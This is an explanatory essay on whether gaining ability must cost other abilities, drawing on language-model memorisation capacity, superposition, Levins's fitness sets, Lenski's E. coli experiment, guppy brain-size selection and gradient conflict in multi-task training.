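Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information the parameters of language models hold. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and trained models from scratch on these biographies. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter.

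*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the strings with the trained model than without it. As they added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

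The gap between 2 and 3.6 probably has several causes. Morris and colleagues' networks only had to reproduce fixed strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to connect each fact to a name across many different wordings and store it in a form usable for answering questions later. Many of Morris and colleagues' networks also saw each string far more than 1,000 times. Both figures measure what training achieved, which may be less than the networks could hold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained only about 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels and a different version of the same kind of network, so there is no universal constant.

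For a network with one billion parameters, these rates give the following totals.

| Material stored | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 megabytes |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 megabytes |
| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 megabytes |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 98 megabytes |

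At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes up 2,000 megabytes, so even the highest rate uses less than a quarter of that memory. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised Morris and colleagues' average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits. The other details bring the total to about 48 bits per person, and recording which names occur adds about 3 more. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can hold about 40 million people. The working city takes almost no extra space because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters, so a network that has learned the locations of the 263 employers can work it out for everyone. The remaining details are independent of each other, so in a full network a million new people displace about a million old ones. Doubling the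 parameters to two billion makes room for about 40 million more.

Released models show a similar contrast between facts and skills. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. At a given size, newer models recalled no more than older ones. On general benchmarks, by contrast, Li cites a trend of ability per parameter doubling about every 3.5 months. Li argues that better methods can fit reasoning and instruction-following into fewer parameters, but that an obscure fact, such as the year a minor contest began, needs its own bits however good the method is. The comparison does not show that the smaller models had run out of room to store facts, since they may also need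 more exposures to learn a rare one.

A network can also fail to learn facts it has room for. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge stored to a twentieth. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced this loss to a factor of two, and showing each useful fact 1,000 times without the token reduced it to a factor of 1.3. The limit on parameters stayed the same, so most of the twentyfold loss came from the training method. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares an ideally trained network to someone packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value for their size. The network leaves out facts that make up a small share of the training text until that share, or the size of the network, passes a threshold.

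A tight budget can even encourage general skills. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When the networks were given more text than they could memorise, they memorised less and got better at predicting passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common.

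### More features than dimensions

A network also needs room to represent the input it is processing. Each layer describes that input with a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's width. The network represents each feature of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction in the space these numbers define. A layer of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small trained networks in 2022, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory that has grown from their work.

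A network can store two features in a single number. Let +1 mean that the first is present, −1 that the second is, and 0 that neither is. If both are present, they cancel out to 0, and the network reads both as absent. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are present in one input in 10,000, and each such input produces two errors. A network that used the number for the first feature alone would miss the second in one input in 100, so sharing causes one-fiftieth as many errors. If each feature were present in more than half of inputs, sharing would cause more errors.

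With more features and a wider layer, the overlaps become smaller. One can measure the overlap of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle. For d features in a layer of width m, the average squared overlap is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. With 50,000 features, this minimum is about 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.00023 at a width of 4,000.

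Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to reproduce lists of features and found that under strong superposition their error also fell roughly as 1/m, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In these models, the squared overlaps in the layer that chooses the next token roughly followed 1/m, and the size-dependent part of the prediction error fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the same rule. Shi and colleagues caution that this match does not identify what causes the error in the rest of the network.

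At a fixed width, there is a tradeoff between the number of features a layer represents and how much they overlap. With d features in a layer of width m, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up, on average, to at least d/m − 1. In a layer of width 1,000, going from 10,000 to 20,000 features raises this minimum from 9 to 19. But an overlap only matters when the overlapping features are active, so adding rare features does little harm. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the most important features each had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the network dropped the least important ones. A layer that is too narrow therefore tends to lose rare or unimportant distinctions first.

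Computing new features takes far more room than representing existing ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network that must report, for each pair of inputs on a list, whether both are active. A layer can represent F features with a width proportional to log F if only a few are active at a time. But a network design that can handle any list of F pairs, in any order, needs parameters totalling at least about F × log F bits. Doubling the number of outputs therefore slightly more than doubles the memory required. Here K(B given A) is close to its full value, because an arbitrary list has no pattern that would shorten its description. A network built for one particular list can be much smaller if the list is regular.

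### Why a broad predictor must be complex

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that breadth requires a minimum amount of memory even when computing time and data are unlimited. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered the same digit-predicting programs as Belot, which learn a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. Suppose a program p can learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n bits. Then

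K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n.

The proof uses the same sequence as Putnam's construction, in which every digit is the opposite of p's prediction. Generating it takes only a copy of p and a few more instructions, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c. Since p gets every digit wrong, the sequence's complexity must be greater than n, and so K(p) + c must be greater than n.

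Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. For n = 1,000, a predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a constant can run every program of up to 1,000 bits and follow one that fits the digits so far. Raising the limit to 1,001 bits doubles the number of candidate programs but adds only about one bit to the predictor, which can still learn every sequence it could before. So the theorem sets a minimum size for a broad predictor, but it does not imply that learning one sequence means losing another. The predictor is useless in practice because it would have to run more than 2^1,000 programs.

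The theorem also limits a program that improves itself in isolation. If it rewrites itself by fixed rules and takes in nothing from outside, anyone can reconstruct its thousandth version from the original program and the number 1,000. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore barely increases, however long its code becomes. To learn all sequences up to a much higher complexity, it needs new information, for example from data or experiments.

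### Learning quickly and doing two things at once

Sharing representations between tasks saves memory and speeds up learning, but it can prevent a network from doing several tasks at once. Sebastian Musslick, the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues first demonstrated this in small networks. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, found the same tradeoff in deeper networks.

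Their networks controlled a simulated drone over an ocean with whales, dolphins and boats. The drone received a GPS position and a camera image, and it could report either a location or a type of object. Pairing each input with each type of report gives four tasks. A network can process the GPS position in one set of units shared by both GPS tasks, or in a separate set for each. With shared units, what it learns about GPS positions for one task helps with the other.

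The problem appears when the drone has to report a location from the GPS position and an object from the image in a single pass. Both inputs and both outputs are then active, and the shared units send signals from each input to each output. The network in effect carries out all four tasks, and the two unwanted ones interfere with the answers. Separate units avoid this interference, but the network learns more slowly because it has to learn about each input twice. Networks tend to develop shared units when trained on one task at a time and separate units when trained on simultaneous tasks.

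Which kind of training is better depends on how much reward is lost by doing tasks one at a time. Ravi and colleagues divided the reward for working serially by 1 + c, so c = 1 halved it. They built an agent that estimated the future rewards of each kind of training and chose between them, without being told c in advance. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) likewise treats the choice as an optimisation problem whose answer depends on the environment.

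This tradeoff affects how many tasks a network can do in one pass, but a network with shared units can still do each task well separately. People have only one brain, which may be why they struggle to do two mental calculations at once. Software can run two copies of the same trained network, one for each task, which takes twice the computation but no extra training.

### Adding memory, tools and time

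Most of these limits depend on what counts as part of the system. At 2 bits per parameter, a one-terabyte disk holds as much as a network of four trillion parameters. A network connected to the disk must be able to look up a fact, but it doesn't have to store it. The network and disk together still contain all the bits, as the formula for K(A and B) requires, but the facts no longer take up parameters that skills could use.

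A tool can do the same for a procedure. *T1* (2025) examines how much a small language model must memorise to check whether a + b = c. Without a tool, the amount grows at least as fast as M³, where M sets the size of the problem. With a tool that does the addition, it falls to zero. A network that had learned the rule for addition would not need to memorise the full table of sums either, so the tool makes up for the model's failure to learn a short rule as well as for its limited memory.

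In a network with a fixed number of parameters and no outside help, unrelated facts and arbitrary computations compete for space once the network is full, and features interfere when the layers are too narrow. More parameters, wider layers and external storage all relax these limits, but they add expense and delay, since a larger network needs more computation for every answer and a search takes longer than recall. An AI that has to answer instantly from its own parameters will therefore face sharper tradeoffs than one that can look things up, run programs and use several copies of itself.

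## Tradeoffs in evolution: theory, selection experiments and brains

Hoel's principle is that adapting a mind to its current problems necessarily makes it worse at others. Much of its appeal comes from evolution, since living things look specialised and no species resembles the superorganism he imagined. But species can become specialised for several reasons, only some of which involve a tradeoff. Biologists have theories that distinguish these reasons, and have tested those theories by breeding bacteria and animals for many generations.

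### When a generalist wins

In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins worked out when natural selection should favour specialists. He described each possible form of an organism by its fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring it leaves) in each of two environments. Together, these pairs of numbers make up the fitness set. Its outer edge is a tradeoff curve, and whether selection favours a generalist depends partly on whether that edge curves outwards or inwards.

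Suppose one kind of insect leaves 10 offspring in hot conditions and 1 in cold, and another kind leaves 1 in hot and 10 in cold. If the edge between them bulges outwards, a generalist might leave 7 in each. If it sags inwards, the best generalist might leave only 4 in each. When every insect spends half its life in each condition, its fitness is the average of its two numbers. Either specialist then averages 5.5, which is worse than the generalist that leaves 7 but better than the one that leaves 4. If hot conditions last more than two thirds of the time, the heat specialist beats even the generalist that leaves 7, because its weighted average then exceeds 7.

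The result changes if the weather stays the same for a whole generation, because growth then multiplies across generations. After one hot generation and one cold one, a specialist has 10 × 1 = 10 descendants, while the weaker generalist has 4 × 4 = 16. A lineage that produced equal numbers of both specialists in every generation would have 5.5 × 5.5 ≈ 30. An insect that could sense the weather and develop into the right specialist each time would have 10 × 10 = 100, minus however many descendants it lost by putting resources into sensing.

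Levins's theory therefore predicts generalists under some conditions and specialists under others. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, noted that nearly all mathematical models of how broad a species' niche should be, including Levins's, assume a tradeoff in which adapting to one environment reduces fitness in others. Hardly anyone had tested that assumption.

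### Two ways to lose an unused ability

A fish population that moves into a dark cave may eventually go blind. One possible reason is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a genetic change that helps in one environment does harm in another. Eyes can be injured or infected, and a growing fish might put the tissue and energy that eyes need into its other senses instead. A mutation that removed the eyes would then spread because it helped in the dark, but it would leave the fish worse off in daylight.

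The other possible reason is mutation accumulation. Mutations that damage the eyes keep appearing by chance. In a lit river, natural selection removes them because fish that cannot see leave fewer offspring. In the cave they make no difference, so some spread through the population by luck, and sight slowly decays without anything improving in exchange. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, points out that the two processes always occur together and that it is hard to tell afterwards which one blinded a particular cavefish. A damaging mutation can also spread by hitchhiking, when it happens to be in the same genome as a helpful one.

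Unlike mutation accumulation, antagonistic pleiotropy is a tradeoff. If sight decayed through mutation accumulation, a population that sometimes needed to see could have kept its sight without giving up any of its adaptations to the dark.

In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and his co-workers produced an extreme case of antagonistic pleiotropy in a virus that infects bacteria. They supplied the enzyme that copies the virus's genome, so the virus no longer had to infect anything, and selected for fast copying. The virus lost 83% of its genome and could no longer infect bacteria. A shorter genome takes less time to copy, so losing the genes for infection directly improved the trait under selection. Cooper's dissertation describes the experiment and suggests that such drastic streamlining may be quite unusual in nature.

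If antagonistic pleiotropy causes the losses, most should come early, while the organism is adapting fastest, and separate populations should tend to lose the same abilities. If mutation accumulation causes them, losses should build up at a steady rate, differ between populations, and come faster where mutations are more frequent.

### How a tradeoff can hide behind a positive correlation

In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong showed how two traits can trade off even when individuals that are better at one are not worse at the other. In their model, an animal acquires resources R, gives a share p of them to one trait, such as growth, and gives the rest to another, such as eggs. The two traits are then pR and (1 − p)R. Within any one animal, each unit that goes to growth is one fewer for eggs. But animals also differ in how much food they find, and those that find more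 can have more of both, so comparing individuals can miss the tradeoff.

The covariance of the two traits measures which effect dominates across the population. It is positive if the traits tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and it equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Suppose that R and p vary independently and that the average share is one half. The product of the traits is p(1 − p)R². The mean of p(1 − p) is 1/4 − Var(p), and the mean of R² is mean(R)² + Var(R). Each trait has a mean of half of mean(R), so the product of their means is mean(R)²/4. Therefore

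covariance = (1/4 − Var(p)) × (mean(R)² + Var(R)) − mean(R)²/4

= Var(R)/4 − Var(p) × (mean(R)² + Var(R)).

The first term comes from differences in how much animals acquire, and the second mainly from differences in how they divide it. Suppose mean(R) is 10 and Var(p) is 0.01, so shares typically differ from one half by about 0.1. If Var(R) is 9, the covariance is 2.25 − 1.09 = 1.16, a correlation of about +0.35. If Var(R) is 1, the covariance is 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76, a correlation of about −0.60. The sign changes when Var(R) is about 4.2. The tradeoff between growth and eggs within each animal is equally strong in both populations, which differ only in how much food intake varies.

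Data on ten species of scorpion fit the model. The correlation between the size and number of offspring tended to be more negative in populations where mothers differed more in how they divided their resources, relative to how much they differed in total investment. David Houle argued in 1991 that positive correlations should be common. Many traits affect how well an animal acquires resources, so more genes probably affect acquisition than affect how the animal divides resources between any particular pair of traits.

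The model casts doubt on some evidence against tradeoffs. Raymond Huey and Paul Hertz found in 1984 that lizards that sprinted fastest at one temperature tended to be fastest at every temperature, and concluded that a higher peak speed did not mean running well over a narrower range of temperatures. But healthier lizards might run faster at all temperatures even if a gene that helped in the heat did harm in the cold. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* has the same weakness where its reply to Hoel relies on the positive correlation between people's mental abilities. If people differ more in overall brain health than in how their brains divide resources between skills, test scores could show a general factor even though skills compete within each brain.

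However, a positive correlation does not show that there is a hidden tradeoff, because traits that never compete can also rise together. The model also does not support the view that tradeoffs prevent general improvement, because a larger R can improve both traits. An animal that splits R equally has 5 units of each trait when R = 10 and 6 of each when R = 12.

### Bacteria that ate only glucose

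One way around the problem is to select for a single ability over many generations and measure what happens to the others. Richard Lenski began the longest experiment of this kind in 1988. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from two almost identical strains and grew them in flasks where glucose was the only food their ancestors could use. Each day his team moved 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, which allowed the bacteria to double about 6.6 times. After 20,000 generations, their competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

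Vaughn Cooper, then Lenski's student, studied how the bacteria's ability to use other foods had changed, and the two published the main results in 2000. They took three clones from each population after 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations and put them on plates with a different food in each well, along with a dye that changed colour when the bacteria respired. The readings were reliable enough to use for 64 foods. The populations as a group had declined on 9 of these foods after 2,000 generations and on 16 after 10,000, and the number did not rise over the next 10,000. Most losses therefore came early and in parallel, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts.

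The experiment also directly tested mutation accumulation. Three of the populations had lost part of their DNA repair machinery before generation 10,000, which made them mutate about 100 times as fast as the others. If unused abilities were decaying by chance, these "mutators" should have lost far more of them. They did slightly worse than the other populations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.199). Cooper and Lenski concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the main cause of the losses.

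In one case, the tradeoff was almost certain. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper isolated bacteria that carried only the mutation responsible, and they grew slightly better on glucose than bacteria without it. But the mutation also arose unusually often, because a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes made those genes easy to delete. The small advantage therefore only partly explains why every population lost the ability.

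Fourteen years later, Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured the same populations again and came to the opposite conclusion. They first repeated the dye test and again found declines on almost every food, but these included glucose, on which the bacteria had plainly improved. One population had evolved the ability to live on citrate, yet its reading on citrate was no different from the others'. The bacteria had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye, whatever they were eating.

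Leiby and Marx then measured growth directly, in shaken plates that resembled the original flasks. The dye test predicted growth poorly. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, it registered respiration even though the bacteria did not grow. Where both tests were positive, it explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. The table gives the number of combinations in which a strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor.

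| Populations | Generation | Faster | Slower | Losses as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| High mutation rate | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| High mutation rate | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses in both groups. After 50,000, gains still outnumbered losses in the populations with a normal mutation rate, although these had spent more than two decades without the other foods. The gains are more striking because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the dye test had shown declines. Heavy losses appeared only in the mutators, where five of the seven strains grew more slowly on nearly every alternative food.

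Random damage also explains why the mutators grew better, relative to their ancestor, at a lower temperature. Most random changes to a protein make it less stable, and unstable proteins work better when cooler. The mutators had evolved at 37°C, but when Leiby and Marx cooled the cultures to 30°C, the mutators' growth relative to their ancestor improved in 98 cases and worsened in 37. In 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had stopped growing on a food, it grew again at 30°C. The populations with a normal mutation rate showed no such pattern.

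Bacteria improved on foods they were not given partly because some mutations improved machinery used for several foods, such as the system that imports both glucose and certain other sugars. Some of the foods were also present without being supplied. *E. coli* excretes acetate as it grows on glucose and runs out of glucose within hours, so a strain that can use the acetate has an advantage for the rest of the day. Growth on acetate improved more, and in more populations, than growth on any other food. Some of the gains therefore came from selection for using those foods, so the totals overstate the side effects of adapting to glucose.

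Leiby and Marx accept that some losses were tradeoffs, including the loss of ribose use and the decline in several populations' ability to use maltose. They add that the only sure way to establish the cause of a particular loss is to alter the bacteria genetically and measure the effect of each mutation separately. But overall, they found "comparatively little tension" between improving on glucose and keeping the ability to use other foods.

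In his 2014 article, Cooper accepted that the dye test had been a less reliable guide to fitness than growth rate and that there were fewer tradeoffs than he had thought. He still attributed the early losses to antagonistic pleiotropy, because mutations with no effect on fitness would have been too few to explain losses that many populations shared. Such mutations spread through a population at the rate they arise. The ancestor acquires about one mutation per thousand genome copies, so at most about two of them would have spread in 2,000 generations. A mutator would have acquired up to about 200 in that time.

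### Whether generalists pay for their breadth

The same populations show a clearer tradeoff in how well they grow at different temperatures. After 20,000 generations at 37°C, they grew faster than their ancestor at moderate temperatures but more slowly below about 20°C and above about 40°C. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, found that the mutators had declined no more at these extremes than the other populations, and that most of the change came in the first 2,000 generations. Both findings suggest antagonistic pleiotropy. The study measured growth rates, so the problem with the dye does not affect these conclusions.

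Even with temperature, the tradeoff can occur in only one direction. Bacteria that evolved at 20°C consistently became worse competitors above about 40°C. Most populations that evolved at 42°C did not become worse in the cold, though one did. If every gain in one environment required a loss in another, adapting to heat should have caused losses as consistently as adapting to cold did.

Biologists would like to predict which abilities will conflict. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* states a general principle that the more similar two tasks are, the less likely they are to interfere. Adapting to one food should therefore do less harm to a cell's use of another if the cell breaks both down by the same chemical pathway. The principle is plausible, but it failed in *E. coli* that had adapted to glucose. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of the bacterium's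 metabolism to estimate how different each food is from glucose in the way the cell processes it, and the estimate did not predict whether growth on that food would improve or decline. Many of the declines were on other sugars, where the principle predicts less harm.

Tradeoffs appear much sooner in other kinds of experiment. When microbes live in a patchy environment, compete for a slow supply of scarce nutrients or have several foods at once, they can split into specialists within tens or hundreds of generations. Leiby and Marx attribute this to natural selection acting on several abilities at the same time. In a flask of glucose, selection favours only one ability. Such experiments can show how often improving that ability harms others, but they don't select for bacteria that are as good as possible at everything. Organisms that must excel at several tasks at once are more likely to reach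 the tradeoff curve.

Whether a generalist loses performance therefore depends on which abilities are involved and how close the organism already is to the tradeoff curve. These experiments are compatible with tradeoffs becoming common once the easy improvements run out, but they contradict the view that any gain must cause a loss of similar size.

### Guppies with larger brains

The closest experimental test of whether greater intelligence involves tradeoffs comes from guppies. A team led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm bred the fish for large or small brains relative to body length. They set up three breeding stocks of 75 pairs each and derived one large-brained and one small-brained line from each stock. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed before dissecting the parents, then bred the next generation from the offspring of the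 parents with the largest or smallest brains. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that by the fifth generation the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons.

After only two generations, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. To test learning, the team trained each female to expect food beside a card with two symbols or beside one with four. They then presented both cards without food and recorded which one each fish swam to first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often (p = 0.006).

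Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this test had measured learning ability. Large-brained fish might, for example, eat more and so get more practice with the cards. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that all the fish had fed every day during the training, because the food beside the cards was the only food they received. A separate test of 24 fish found no difference in how readily the two kinds ate, but a test that small could have missed a modest difference. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in their preference for two or four symbols, so an inborn preference is an unlikely explanation.

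Later tests gave mixed results on how far the benefit extends. Male guppies are hard to motivate with food, so in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues put a female at the end of a maze. The large-brained males learned the route faster. But when researchers tested females by repeatedly changing which of two choices earned a reward, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategies.

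The tradeoffs in the guppies fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, and they suggested that human ancestors could support a larger brain because their guts shrank. The large-brained guppies' smaller guts did not compensate by digesting food more efficiently, and the large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies, since larger brains may involve different tradeoffs in other species.

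Some traits even improved together. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that males from lines with larger brains also had more pronounced sexual traits. The experiment compares lines bred for larger and smaller brains, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from large-brained fish improving and how much from small-brained fish declining. Its main limitation for the dispute about minds is that the losses it found were in digestion, growth and reproduction. It shows that learning ability takes energy, but it gives no evidence that improving one mental skill weakens another.

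### Why humans are not smarter already

Evolution has not given people better memories, though these would seem useful, and some psychologists see this as a sign that human mental abilities are already in balance. Joe Tsien's group reported in 1999 that mice with more of a certain receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory, learned and remembered better. The change is simple, yet no natural population is known to have it, so it presumably does some harm outside the laboratory.

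One possible kind of harm arises within a single task. Suppose someone searches a series of documents for useful facts and finds a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the facts in each after t minutes, so that each extra minute yields less. Finding the next document takes 5 minutes. The reader's overall rate is then

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

Someone who gives up after 1 minute collects the equivalent of about 4.5 complete documents an hour. This rises to 6.3 at the best stopping time, about 2.9 minutes, and falls to 4.0 at 10 minutes. More persistence therefore helps a reader who stops too early but harms one who already stops at the right time. Ecologists apply the same reasoning to animals deciding when to leave one patch of food for another.

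Drugs that improve concentration sometimes have this uneven effect. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues reported in 2009 that amphetamine raised low performers' scores on a test of remote word associations and lowered high performers' scores. But a mind that chose its own stopping time would lose nothing from being able to concentrate longer. The best possible rate can also change. If a better index cut the time to find the next document from 5 minutes to 1 minute, the reader could collect about 14 documents' worth an hour by moving on after a minute and a half.

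The other kind of harm falls on a different ability. If a brain divides 100 units of energy between two abilities, and each is worth the square root of the energy it receives, the best split is 50 and 50. Moving 10 units from the second ability to the first gains 0.67 and loses 0.75. Once evolution has found the best split, any change to it loses more than it gains, so enhancing one ability could do harm even if evolution never reached any limit on intelligence as such. This harm depends on the total staying at 100. With 110 units, the first ability can have 60 without any loss to the second.

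Some people with exceptional abilities seem to show such losses. The psychologist Alexander Luria could find no limit to the memory of a man named Shereshevskii. But Shereshevskii complained that he could not remember faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. Hoel cited savants, who have an extraordinary ability, such as instant calculation, but severe difficulties in other areas. If these abilities weaken others, perhaps every brain is subject to the same tradeoff.

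In the essay on "organic lunches", Kaura replied that not all savants have notable impairments. If the way thinking works meant that a savant's ability required a loss, savants who function well would be hard to explain. Kaura suggested that a head injury or unusual development usually just damages the brain, but occasionally rearranges it in a way that improves one skill and that evolution could not have reached by small steps. The same event can then cause both the gift and the impairment without one requiring the other. One savant without impairments is enough to refute the claim that the ability always requires a loss, but a few such cases cannot show how often the two are linked. The neuroscientist Allan Snyder has reported that temporarily suppressing part of the brain with magnetic pulses can bring out savant-like skills in ordinary people. If so, some of these skills are already present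 but other brain activity interferes with them, and a system that could switch off its own parts could avoid this interference.

### Three reasons an evolved limit may not bind an engineer

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the question of why people are not smarter into a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for proposed human improvements. If a change would be beneficial, they ask, why have we not already evolved to be that way? If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

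The first is that the terms of the tradeoff have changed. The human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For ancestors who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy could be fatal. People with reliable food might accept burning more calories in exchange for more mental energy. The birth canal, which walking upright keeps narrow, also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed this limit. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that mathematics and reading matter far more now than they did to hunter-gatherers. Better handling of symbols might be worthwhile today even if it took over brain tissue now used for smell or navigation.

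The second answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, while people value many other things, so a trait can be worth having even if it reduces the number of children. The third is that evolution could not have made the change. It works through small modifications of existing bodies, and each modified organism has to survive, whereas an engineer can start from a goal and work backwards with materials that no organism can grow.

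Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about drugs and genetic changes, where their challenge is often a good reason for caution. Stimulants let people sleep less, for example, but nobody fully understands what sleep does, so sleeping less may be unsafe even if it causes no obvious harm. All three answers apply more strongly to machines, because engineers do not have to modify a working human body. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip uses several hundred, and a data centre contains thousands of them. Humans also evolved under demands that software does not face, such as passing through a birth canal, resisting infection and raising children.

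Kaura gives further examples of biological limits. Human neurons can't get much smaller before random openings of their ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical signals, would make them fire by mistake. A larger brain needs longer connections, and its signals travel slowly. Evolution also selected people for getting along in a group, where being likeable or relying on a cleverer neighbour can work better than solving a problem alone. A machine need not share these compromises, and evidence about brains does not show what its own tradeoffs are.

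### What carries over to machines

Like a larger brain, a larger network has drawbacks. It needs more chips and electricity for every answer, and signals between distant chips take time. These demands can limit how much intelligence is worth buying for a given job. As in the guppies, however, they draw on the overall budget and do not make a network that is better at physics worse at law.

Animals and machines must also both decide when to stop. An AI agent with an hour to answer a question must choose between following one idea further and trying another, and the best choice depends on how quickly each idea stops producing useful results. No amount of intelligence removes this choice, although faster search and better guesses about which ideas will succeed can improve what the agent achieves in the hour.

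Hoel argued that specialists would outcompete any general intelligence. Levins's theory supports this only where the tradeoff is steep and the organism cannot adjust to its environment. The insect that developed into the right specialist each time had ten times as many descendants as a fixed specialist after two generations. Animals can rarely do this because they cannot rebuild their bodies from one hour to the next. A computer can switch programs to suit each task, though it may sometimes choose the wrong one.

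Mutation accumulation is a more practical warning for a system that changes itself. If an AI checks each new version only on programming, it may accept changes that damage its translation, much as the bacteria kept mutations that damaged their use of foods they never encountered. The results from the mutators suggest that the danger grows with the number of unchecked changes. Better programming would not require this damage, though, and regular tests of translation could catch it. Lenski's team froze samples of every population every 500 generations, so they could go back to bacteria that still had a lost ability. A developer can store old versions of a model in the same way, but must first notice that a skill is gone, and testing thousands of skills after every change takes time and computing power.

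## Experiments that train one model on many tasks

Selection in Lenski's flasks favoured a single ability, but researchers can train a neural network on many tasks at once. They can also train a second network on just one of those tasks and compare how well the two networks perform it. Transfer is negative if the jointly trained network does worse and positive if it does better. Both are common, and the same two tasks can help each other in one network and harm each other in another.

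### How training on one task can harm another

A network's loss on a task measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The simplest way to train on two tasks is to add their gradients, g1 and g2, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If η sets the size of the step, the loss on task 1 changes by about

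−η × g1·(g1 + g2),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two gradients conflict when g1·g2 is negative. A small step that follows only one task's gradient then makes the other task worse.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, with g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−0.6, 0.8). The gradients conflict, because g1·g2 = −0.6. A step on their sum with learning rate η changes the loss on task 1 by −η × (g1·g1 + g1·g2) = −η × (1 − 0.6) = −0.4η. The loss on task 2 falls by the same amount. A separate step for each task would have reduced its loss by 1η, so the conflict slows learning without raising either loss.

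If g2 is instead three times as large, or (−1.8, 2.4), the loss on task 1 rises by 0.8η and the loss on task 2 falls by 7.2η. The angle between the gradients is the same, and task 1 gets worse only because g2 now dominates the sum.

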